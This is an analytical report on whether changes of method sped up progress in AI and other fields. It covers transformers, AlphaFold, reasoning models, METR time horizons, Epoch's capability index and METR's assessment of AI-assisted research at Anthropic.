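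The transformer, published in 2017, changed the method in the middle of this period. It links words directly instead of keeping a running summary of the preceding words. To test whether it changed the rate of progress, Ho and colleagues let the halving time differ before and after a cutoff year, and tried every cutoff from 2016 to 2020. Progress was always faster after the cutoff, but usually only slightly. The difference was large only for a cutoff at the start of 2017. The earliest standard transformer language model in the data dates from 2018, so if transformers had caused a lasting speed-up, a 2018 cutoff should show it at least as clearly. Data from before 2017 are sparse, so the 2017 result may be an accident of a few early models. Ho and colleagues also say that their test has too little statistical power to rule out a smaller change.

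"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that the transformer brought a one-off 7.2-fold gain in compute efficiency, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The upper end of the confidence interval is 46-fold, or nearly four years.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new designs at several small amounts of training computation and found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount. At a performance level that a transformer reaches with about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, all the tested innovations together reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Extrapolated to the scale of training in 2023, about 10²² operations, the results imply that the switch from LSTM to transformer alone reduced it by a factor of 352 and made up 72% of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues estimate a factor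 of only 6.6 at nearly the same scale.

Most of this fifty-fold disagreement probably comes from the formulas. Ho and colleagues multiplied the transformer's loss by a constant but gave both designs the same exponents, so in their formula the advantage can hardly change with scale. The 2025 experiments measured each design's exponents separately. The advantage does seem to grow with scale, since Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers when both are small. However, the figure of 352 depends on extrapolating over a factor of about ten million, so an error of only 0.05 in the fitted exponent would change it more than twofold.

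If the transformer's advantage does grow with scale, it would have reduced the computation needed only slightly at the scale of 2018 models and far more at that of 2023 models. The data would then show faster progress over several years rather than a jump when researchers adopted it. A 352-fold reduction equals about six years of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues found, so their finding that the rate barely changed should be treated with caution. They also cannot separate the transformer's effect on the perplexity record from that of greater computation, which rose sharply in 2018 and 2019. On the four senses of survival, the evidence supports the view that there was no large immediate jump, leaves open whether the slope changed, and does not test forecasts. The meaning of a gain probably held up less well, since researchers changed how they split text into words and may have come to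 favour more flattering ways of scoring.

### CASP and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and for decades biologists have tried to predict the shape from the sequence. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in the Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP). According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved or are about to solve, and entrants have three weeks to send in predictions.

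The main score is GDT, the global distance test. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and find the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of their true positions. GDT is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 20%, 40%, 70% and 90% of its amino acids within these distances scores 55. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* explains that a score of about 20 means the prediction is largely random.

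For most of CASP's history, the best way to predict a protein's structure was to find a related protein whose structure was already known, because related proteins keep nearly the same fold even when their sequences are very different. Gains from 1998 to 2002 came mainly from better searches for distant relatives and helped with targets of medium difficulty. Methods based on physics worked for some small proteins but not for large ones. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) lists among the highlights of the 2006 round that models had become better than copies of the single best relative and that automatic servers were catching up with expert teams. None of these improvements solved the hardest targets, those with no detectable relative of known structure.

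The scores from different rounds are not strictly comparable. *Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13*, by assessors of the 2018 round, explains that each round has new targets and that targets had grown much larger since 2014. As predictors improved, assessors also began to score bigger and more complex pieces of structure as single units. Scores can therefore stay flat even when predictions have improved.

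The next gains were too large for this to explain. On the hardest targets, the best median score was about 40 in 2016. In 2018 DeepMind's AlphaFold scored about 59, and the next team about 52. In 2020 a redesigned AlphaFold had a median score of 87 on the hardest targets and 92.4 on all targets. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* reports that AlphaFold's 2020 standardised score, which measures how far a group stands above the average entrant, was two to three times that of any other group.

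Some structural biologists saw AlphaFold as a continuation of earlier work with evolutionary data. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a matching mutation in the other, so comparing many related sequences reveals which parts are in contact. *Improving fragment-based ab initio protein structure assembly using low-accuracy contact-map predictions* reports that most programs in the 2018 round used contact maps derived from such comparisons. DeepMind's 2018 program used a deep network to predict distances between amino acids from the same kind of data, and the 2020 version used a single network to predict the atoms' positions from the data. The paper on crystallographic phasing lists correlated mutations and contact prediction among the sources of AlphaFold's success and notes that other groups also improved greatly in 2020.

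The scores partly support the argument. In 2018 the runner-up was already about 12 points above the best result of 2016, so about two thirds of that round's gain would have come without DeepMind. The argument is much weaker for 2020, when no other group came close. By the definition used here, AlphaFold was a partial change of method, because it kept the evolutionary data and replaced the way earlier programs turned them into a structure. Deep networks in speech recognition also replaced one component and kept the rest. In both cases performance departed from its earlier trend, even though most of the method was familiar.

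A forecast made in 2016 would have missed AlphaFold's scores by a wide margin. A line through the 2016 and 2018 scores gives about 78 for 2020, nine points below the actual score of 87. There are too few rounds to tell whether AlphaFold brought two jumps or one steeper slope, and a score of 87 leaves little room for further gains that could settle the question. The GDT formula stayed the same throughout, but the targets grew larger, so a given score was probably harder to achieve in 2020 than in 2002.

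### What came before each change

Including the three earlier fields, the cases fall into three groups.

| Field | Before the change of method | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Steady gains | No speed-up in ratings |
| Go (neural networks) | Three-year standstill | Much faster |
| Image recognition | Two scores | Sharp drop in error, then faster |
| Speech recognition | Stall after about 2004 | Faster, after a delay |
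| Word prediction (transformer) | Sparse data, no visible stall | No clear change in the compute trend |
| Protein structure | Slow on hard targets, then rapid gains from 2016 to 2018 | Much faster |

Progress was much faster after a stall or a long slow period, unlike in chess. Six cases can suggest a pattern but cannot establish a rule, and fields that stalled and never recovered are less likely to appear in such a list. The pattern also does not help predict when a stall will end. The stall in speech recognition probably lasted about three times as long as the one in Go, and Fortner declared the field dead only a year before Seide, Li and Yu published their result.

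## Language models and the arrival of reasoning models

Two measures of language models, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), have risen faster since 2024. The speed-up seems real, since a forecast made in early 2025 at the old rate was nearly four times too low within a year. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, a partial change of method, in September 2024. They probably caused only part of the speed-up, because models without long written reasoning were already improving faster by mid-2024. The evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

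### How METR and Epoch score a model

METR gives people and AI models the same software tasks, each with written instructions and a program that marks the result. Several engineers attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no usable times for 29% of its 228 tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. Each AI model also attempts the tasks, usually several times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, analysts then fit a logistic curve for each model:

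ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in minutes, a reflects the model's strength, and b is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the right-hand side is zero, or 2^(a/b) minutes. If a is 6 and b is 1, the horizon is 64 minutes. The same model would succeed on 88% of 16-minute tasks and 12% of 256-minute tasks, and its 80% horizon would be only about 25 minutes. A horizon of one hour therefore doesn't mean that people can rely on a model for an hour's work.

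The ECI combines scores from many benchmarks on an arbitrary scale, using the formula given earlier. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Because the scale has no natural unit such as minutes, Epoch can pool very different tests, but a single point is hard to interpret. Scores shift slightly whenever Epoch refits the index. For example, GPT-4 scores 125.8 in one edition and 126.2 in a later one.

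The ECI rises in a straight line and the time horizon rises exponentially, mostly because they use different scales. In METR's formula, the horizon doubles every time a/b rises by one, so a steady gain in ability produces a constant doubling time. ECI points measure ability directly, so the same steady gain produces a straight line.

### What reasoning models added

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then adjust it with examples and human ratings so that it follows instructions. For a reasoning model, they add a long stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem many times and writes out its steps. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. For programming problems, software tests check the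 code. Developers can therefore run millions of attempts without anyone reading them.

Writing out long working also lets a model use more computation on a question. A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it writes, and can use everything it has already written. If it writes 10,000 words of working before a 200-word answer, it does about 50 times as much computation as if it had answered immediately. It can also notice a mistake and try another approach.

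Some developers have released versions of the same model with and without long reasoning, and comparing them gives a rough idea of how much long reasoning improves performance. The scores below are from Epoch AI's table of ECI values.

| Developer | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024: 133.1 | R1, January 2025: 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024: 135.2 | Flash Thinking, January 2025: 136.2 | 1.0 |
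| Alibaba | Qwen3 Instruct, July 2025: 139.0 | Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025: 144.8 | 5.7 |

Each score is uncertain by several points, so Google's small gain could be larger or zero. The pairs also cannot show how much of any gain came from the extra training and how much from the extra computation per answer.

The frontier record jumped by a similar amount. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first two reasoning models, scored 136.6 in September 2024, up from the previous best of 130.0 in June. The record had risen by about 3 points a year since GPT-4, so by AI Impacts' method o1-mini was about two years ahead of the trend. At the 8 points a year that Epoch estimates for a longer period, it was about seven months ahead. Both figures are far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, so reasoning models did not produce a large jump. There is stronger evidence that the slope of the trend changed.

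### The change in slope

Epoch AI fitted a bent line to the ECI record and found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year instead of 8. In a later table, it puts the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI reports that the best score on its own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

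The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the starting point. After GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, the ECI record rose by only 1.4 points in thirteen months. Measured from GPT-4, progress became about ten times faster, rather than twice as fast. Epoch avoided this problem by including models from before GPT-4, but few of those have reliable scores. GPT-3.5's 90% interval runs from 104 to 122, a range equal to about two years of progress at the earlier rate.

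METR's series also shows a speed-up. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of its task suite, and re-estimated 14 models on it. The table gives the fitted doubling times.

| Period covered | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The horizon grows about 3.6-fold each year at a doubling time of 196 days and about 17-fold at 89 days. The 196-day figure in the right-hand column includes old scores for pre-2023 models, which METR did not retest. It also covers the recent fast years, so the doubling time before 2024 was presumably longer than 196 days.

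METR had to expand its task suites because few tasks were left that the best models couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks used to estimate the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. The January suite has 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them.

In November 2026 METR extended its tests again, adding some tasks that would take people far longer than any in the January suite (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing *The Information*, gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, compared with 89 days in January, and a horizon of about one working week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. METR changed the tasks between the two estimates, and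 the choice of suite alone had already moved the figure by 20 days, so the longer doubling time doesn't show that progress slowed.

### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI's April 2026 study tested more thoroughly whether progress had accelerated. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. Three were a straight line, a line that could bend, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five steepened over time, ranging from a slight upward curve to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date.

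The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each one, Epoch ran repeated forecast tests and compared the curves mainly on how well they predicted the next six months. It did this on four versions of each dataset, including one with only record-setting models and another with only the main numbered releases of three developers.

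The pair of lines predicted best on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch concluded it could not determine the current growth rate precisely. This matters for forecasts because the pair of lines implies steady progress at the new rate, while the steepening curves imply that the rate will keep rising.

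A forecaster in early 2024 could not have used the winning curve, because there were no reasoning models to fit a line to. Its success shows that splitting the models into two groups fits past results well, but not that anyone could have predicted the break. Reasoning models are also mostly newer than the others, so some of the difference between the two lines may come from other improvements that arrived at the same time.

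WeirdML was the exception and showed no speed-up. Epoch suggests this is because the benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. If this is right, the speed-up depends on how closely a test resembles the training, but the WeirdML series is too short to establish this.

### Extending the old trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet

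In March 2025, a month after Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR published its first estimate that horizons doubled about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of 60 minutes on the new suite. The table projects forward from that horizon at one doubling every 207 days, just under seven months, and compares the result with METR's later measurements. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

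| Model | Release | Forecast | Measured | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 71 minutes | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.5 hours | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.2 hours | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The forecast was too low every time, falling below even the lower end of each interval. On the old trend, a 12-hour horizon would have arrived in March 2027, about thirteen months after Opus 4.6.

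The starting value is uncertain too. METR's interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet runs from 32 to 106 minutes, and a forecast that starts from 106 minutes is close to the measured value for o3 and within the intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6 it gives only 5.6 hours, which is less than half of METR's estimate but just inside the interval for that estimate. The interval is very wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks remain that could show its limit. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy".

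The change of suite probably accounts for only a small part of the error. A forecaster in March 2025 would have used the old suite, on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 56 minutes, and would have forecast 3.0 hours for Opus 4.6. Moving to the new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, the largest increase among the models METR tested on both. If Opus 4.6 gained as much, its horizon on the old suite would have been about 7.7 hours, still more than twice the forecast.

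However, the series was so irregular before February 2025 that an error this large is less surprising than it looks. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023. At the old rate, GPT-4o should have reached about 15 minutes in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 38 minutes in February 2025. METR measured about 5 and 60 minutes, so the best models had fallen well behind the trend and then moved ahead of it within nine months. If growth typically strays from its average by two doublings in a year, Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula gives a typical one-year error of about 2.2 doublings, assuming six years of history. The error for Opus 4.6 was 1.9 doublings. Measurement noise probably exaggerates the past swings, so the typical error should be smaller and the Opus 4.6 error somewhat more surprising.

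A forecast based on the most recent data would have been much better. METR's original 2025 report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months, though only six models supported this. That rate gives a horizon of 5 to 14 hours for Opus 4.6. But in computer Go, forecasts based on the latest few years did worse than those based on the long-run rate, so neither the recent rate nor the long-run rate is reliably the better one to extrapolate.

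### What else changed in 2024

The date when the trend bent is poor evidence about whether reasoning models caused the speed-up, because two estimates for METR's series are six months apart. The bent-line fit described earlier put the break in about April 2024, several months before OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch puts it in October 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared. Some people doubt that reasoning models caused the speed-up because the trend seems to have bent before they appeared, and Epoch's breakpoint for the ECI is also in April 2024.

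A fit made of two connected straight lines is also likely to date the change too early if the series jumped. Suppose the ECI record had been rising by 3 points a year, jumped by 6 points when reasoning models arrived in September 2024, and then rose by 14 points a year. Extended backwards, the new line meets the old one 6/(14 − 3) = 0.55 years earlier, around the end of February 2024. Because its lines must connect, the fit will tend to put the breakpoint near that date, even if nothing changed until September. A breakpoint in April is therefore compatible with reasoning models having caused the whole speed-up.

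The scores of non-reasoning models are better evidence against that explanation, because they don't depend on estimating when the trend changed. In Epoch's table, the best score by a non-reasoning model rose from 126.2 in March 2023 to 127.6 in April 2024, or about 1 point a year. It then rose to 137.6 in February 2025, or about 11 points a year, when the list ends with GPT-4.5. Epoch's published figure of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models averages these two periods, the second of which was almost as fast as the 14 points a year of the reasoning era.

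Something other than long written reasoning was therefore improving models from about mid-2024. Developers may already have been using reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers to train models that answered directly. Some observers suspected this of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming for its date. Better training data and larger models are other possible causes. Part of the increase may also have been a recovery from the slow year after GPT-4, since measuring from a low point makes improvement look faster.

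Reasoning models could still be the main reason the fast rate lasted. Adding reasoning to a given model raised its score by 1 to 7 points in the pairs above, but the record rose by 26 points in the 21 months after o1-mini, so developers must have kept improving the models after adding reasoning. They most likely did this by spending more on reinforcement learning and on computation per answer, which were still small enough in 2024 to grow very quickly. For this reason, a LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing budgets.

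### Whether the measures exaggerate the speed-up

Changes in the tests explain some of the faster growth in time horizons. When METR moved from its old suite to its new one, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower early estimates and higher late ones made the trend steeper, shortening the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. But growth was also faster from 2024 on the old suite, with a doubling time of 109 days compared with 196 for the whole period.

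Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which models can cross with little real improvement. The best models crossed it between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1, which had a horizon of about 40 minutes, in December 2024. Both proposed dates for the bend fall within this period, so the speed-up could be an artefact of measuring difficulty in minutes.

The later data make this unlikely. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in nine months, a doubling time of 113 days. These horizons are all outside the flat range, where difficulty rises almost steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability on METR's tasks without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these abilities matched the logarithms of METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's formula assumes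 that difficulty and the logarithm of time rise together, so in practice its chart tracks ability more closely than task length. Their result is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4o could do exactly the tasks that take people five minutes, but it gives little reason to doubt that models improved faster after 2024.

The problem could return as METR adds longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian point out that nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising with task length at the same rate beyond about 30 hours. If week-long tasks turn out to be hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, horizons will rise quickly without much improvement in ability. If difficulty rises more steeply, progress will seem to slow. The 3.6-month doubling time from November 2026 is less certain than the earlier figures because it depends partly on such long tasks.

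A more serious concern is that the measures share a bias. The ECI, METR's horizons and Epoch's mathematics index all show a speed-up, but they do not confirm it independently because programming and mathematics dominate all three. Developers can train models directly on these subjects by reinforcement learning. The same bias affects METR's study of Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the study found progress 1.9 times faster since October 2025, but that METR warned its index of easily checked tasks may overstate the improvement.

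### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that a program cannot check, to see whether progress on tasks it can check carries over to them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist known for doubting forecasts of rapid AI progress, welcomed the new tests and said the results did not surprise him.

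High scores on the ECI don't guarantee good work either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead the index.

The gap can be large. In OpenAI's internal data, its AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to iXBT. That suggests a 50% horizon of at most a few hours on real work, whereas METR's latest estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about a working week. The difference between checkable and judgement-heavy work does not fully explain the results, however. Agents succeeded on 72% of technical questions but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models, although a computer can check much of that code. OpenAI's staff did rate the agents as weaker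 than themselves at choosing promising research directions and at judging the quality of code, data and writing.

It is less clear whether agents are improving more slowly on real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks, and points out that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. But OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March, and by autumn they completed 35% of tasks twice as long, so by this measure the horizon more than doubled in about seven months. Both findings can be true if agents are succeeding on more of the long tasks while still failing on a persistent share of the short ones. OpenAI warns that its staff may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved.

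Nobody has a comparable series for judgement-heavy tasks from before 2024, so it is unknown whether the speed-up extended to them. This cannot be inferred from the trends in the ECI and the time horizon. METR's new results show that models are still weak at designing evaluations and grading arguments, but models could be weak at these tasks and still be improving quickly.

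## AI-assisted research and the pace of progress since late 2025

Since about October 2025, Anthropic's models seem to have improved roughly twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers. METR researchers concluded after eleven weeks examining the company's internal data that most of this speed-up probably now comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The public record of the best models shows no such doubling. A second break in the trend, after the one in 2024, is therefore plausible at Anthropic but not established for the field.

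### A borderline change of method

AI-assisted research is not a change of method by the definition used for chess and Go, because it replaces nothing inside the models. Researchers use AI agents to write code and run experiments, but they still train language models in much the same way. The closest precedent is EfficientNet, an image classifier designed partly by architecture search, which counted as an improvement within the old method. But AI agents can help with every part of a model's development at once, so they could change the rate of progress without any visible change in the models.

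To show a break in the trend, the best scores would therefore have to rise faster than a line fitted to the data up to October 2025, by more than the noise, and for long enough that one unusual model could not explain it. Such a break would not establish that AI caused it, because extra computing or staff could also speed up progress.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, summarises Anthropic's safety policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). According to her summary, the policy sets two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI, rather than more computing or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. The first condition is demanding because it uses the fastest earlier rate. Comparing with an average that includes a slow spell would give a higher ratio.

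### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic showed METR its benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work.

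In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on redacted material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said details of what drives the speed-up would give competitors a roadmap. As METR itself says, outsiders can therefore examine the argument from benchmark scores but have to take much of the rest on trust.

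METR and Anthropic also interpret some of the same evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL, METR also thinks Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration.

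### The 1.9-fold estimate

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Drawing also on the redacted evidence, METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and the project's staff disagreed with one another.

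METR's estimate of the acceleration depends as much on the choice of analysis as on noise in the scores. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The drop to 1.4 is probably partly due to Anthropic's slow start. METR lists an unusually low growth rate from 2023 to 2025 among the reasons why it may be overstating the acceleration. A company can nearly double its pace partly by catching up. To use invented rates, if Anthropic had been gaining 10 points a year while the best models from all companies gained 14, an acceleration of 1.9 would take Anthropic to 19 points a year, which is only about 1.4 times the field's old rate.

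METR also warns that the AECI focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that METR itself may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and AECI scores have at times grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which addresses a concern Todd raised earlier in the year. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had warned that a striking new result on agentic tasks was a single data point and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that could not continue.

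METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. If Anthropic is now progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7, so without AI it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure.

Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and that they leave open how much came from AI. Their finding is compatible with METR's, because companies pay for staff, data, computing for experiments and the AI agents themselves as well as training compute.

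Cotra explains that doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much larger speed-up in research labour. Suppose growth in training compute and better algorithms each supplied half of past progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiment compute matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, and tripling that rate takes nine times the labour. Her range for the required speed-up is four to nine times, or perhaps ten after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

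Estimates of the labour speed-up differ widely. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Using standard economic assumptions, he estimated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though others at METR disagree.

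OpenAI instead asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and iXBT reports a median answer of 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as productive as a full team without agents, the agents multiply labour by about 1.7. The table applies Cotra's simple model to these figures, assuming that compute and algorithms each supplied half of earlier progress and making no allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

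| Evidence | Labour speed-up | Implied overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, trade against headcount | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Kwa, lower bound | 2 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic staff with Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff with newest internal model | about 12 | 2.2 |

The Anthropic self-reports fit METR's doubling well, but they come from informal polls and interviews, and METR calls them hard to interpret. OpenAI's question probably produces an underestimate, because people may value colleagues for judgement that agents lack. Still, answers that differ sevenfold are weak evidence for any precise share. The 80% figure depends mainly on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

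### Public and internal records

Epoch AI's trend line through the best public scores on its index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024, based on data up to September 2026. If the pace had increased 1.9-fold in October 2025, the best score would have been about 11 or 12 points above that line by September 2026, a gap too large to miss. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen only 17% faster than Epoch's line since August 2025.

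These records could still miss a speed-up, because Epoch can only score the systems it can test. Three Anthropic models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased when METR reported. According to the newsletter thezvi, someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Claude Mythos and otherwise an unchanged rate. The newsletter reports that adding the newest internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

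A constant delay between training and release does not hide a change of slope, but only makes it appear later. A growing delay does hide it:

public rate = internal rate × (1 − growth in the delay per year).

If the internal rate doubles from 14 to 28 points a year while the delay grows by six months each year, the public rate is 28 × 0.5 = 14, and the public line stays straight. If the delay grows by only three months a year, the public rate is 21, so half of the speed-up is visible. Model 2 had been delayed by at least three months by early November, so such delays could hide part of a doubling but probably not all of it.

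The record also combines several companies, so a company that is behind but improving faster does not change the best score until it takes the lead. This may explain more of the difference between METR's and Epoch's results than unreleased models do, since METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies.

Adding unreleased models can also create a false break in the trend. Suppose a company releases every model three months after training ends. An analyst who dates old models by release and new ones by the end of training would count a year's progress as taking nine months, overstating the pace by a third. Using the same kind of date for every model avoids this error.

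### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often the company's coding agents complete researchers' tasks without human help. OpenAI estimates each task's length by how long a person would need. One can estimate a time horizon from the success rates by applying METR's logistic formula and treating the two groups in the table as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

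| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the implied 80% horizon hardly moved. The 80% figures are rough because they extrapolate from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes, but they are close to the 16 minutes that Naam calculates for OpenAI after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He puts Google's figure at about nine minutes. The two horizons probably differ because agents still fail some short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions.

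Naam's main complaint is that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimates that 80% horizons predicted from ECI scores are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap comes from METR's human timings, which describe generally skilled programmers, while a specialist may be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times. Even a 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, does not show how fast AI is progressing, because it could stay the same size while both measures grow.

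His argument about growth is stronger, because a benchmark trend means little in practice if reliable performance on real work does not follow it. The OpenAI data support him at 80% success but much less at 50%. They cannot show whether progress sped up in October 2025, because both data points, March and October 2026, fall after that date. The rates could also have risen because staff delegated a different mix of tasks, since rates vary by task. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 79% for monitoring training runs, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

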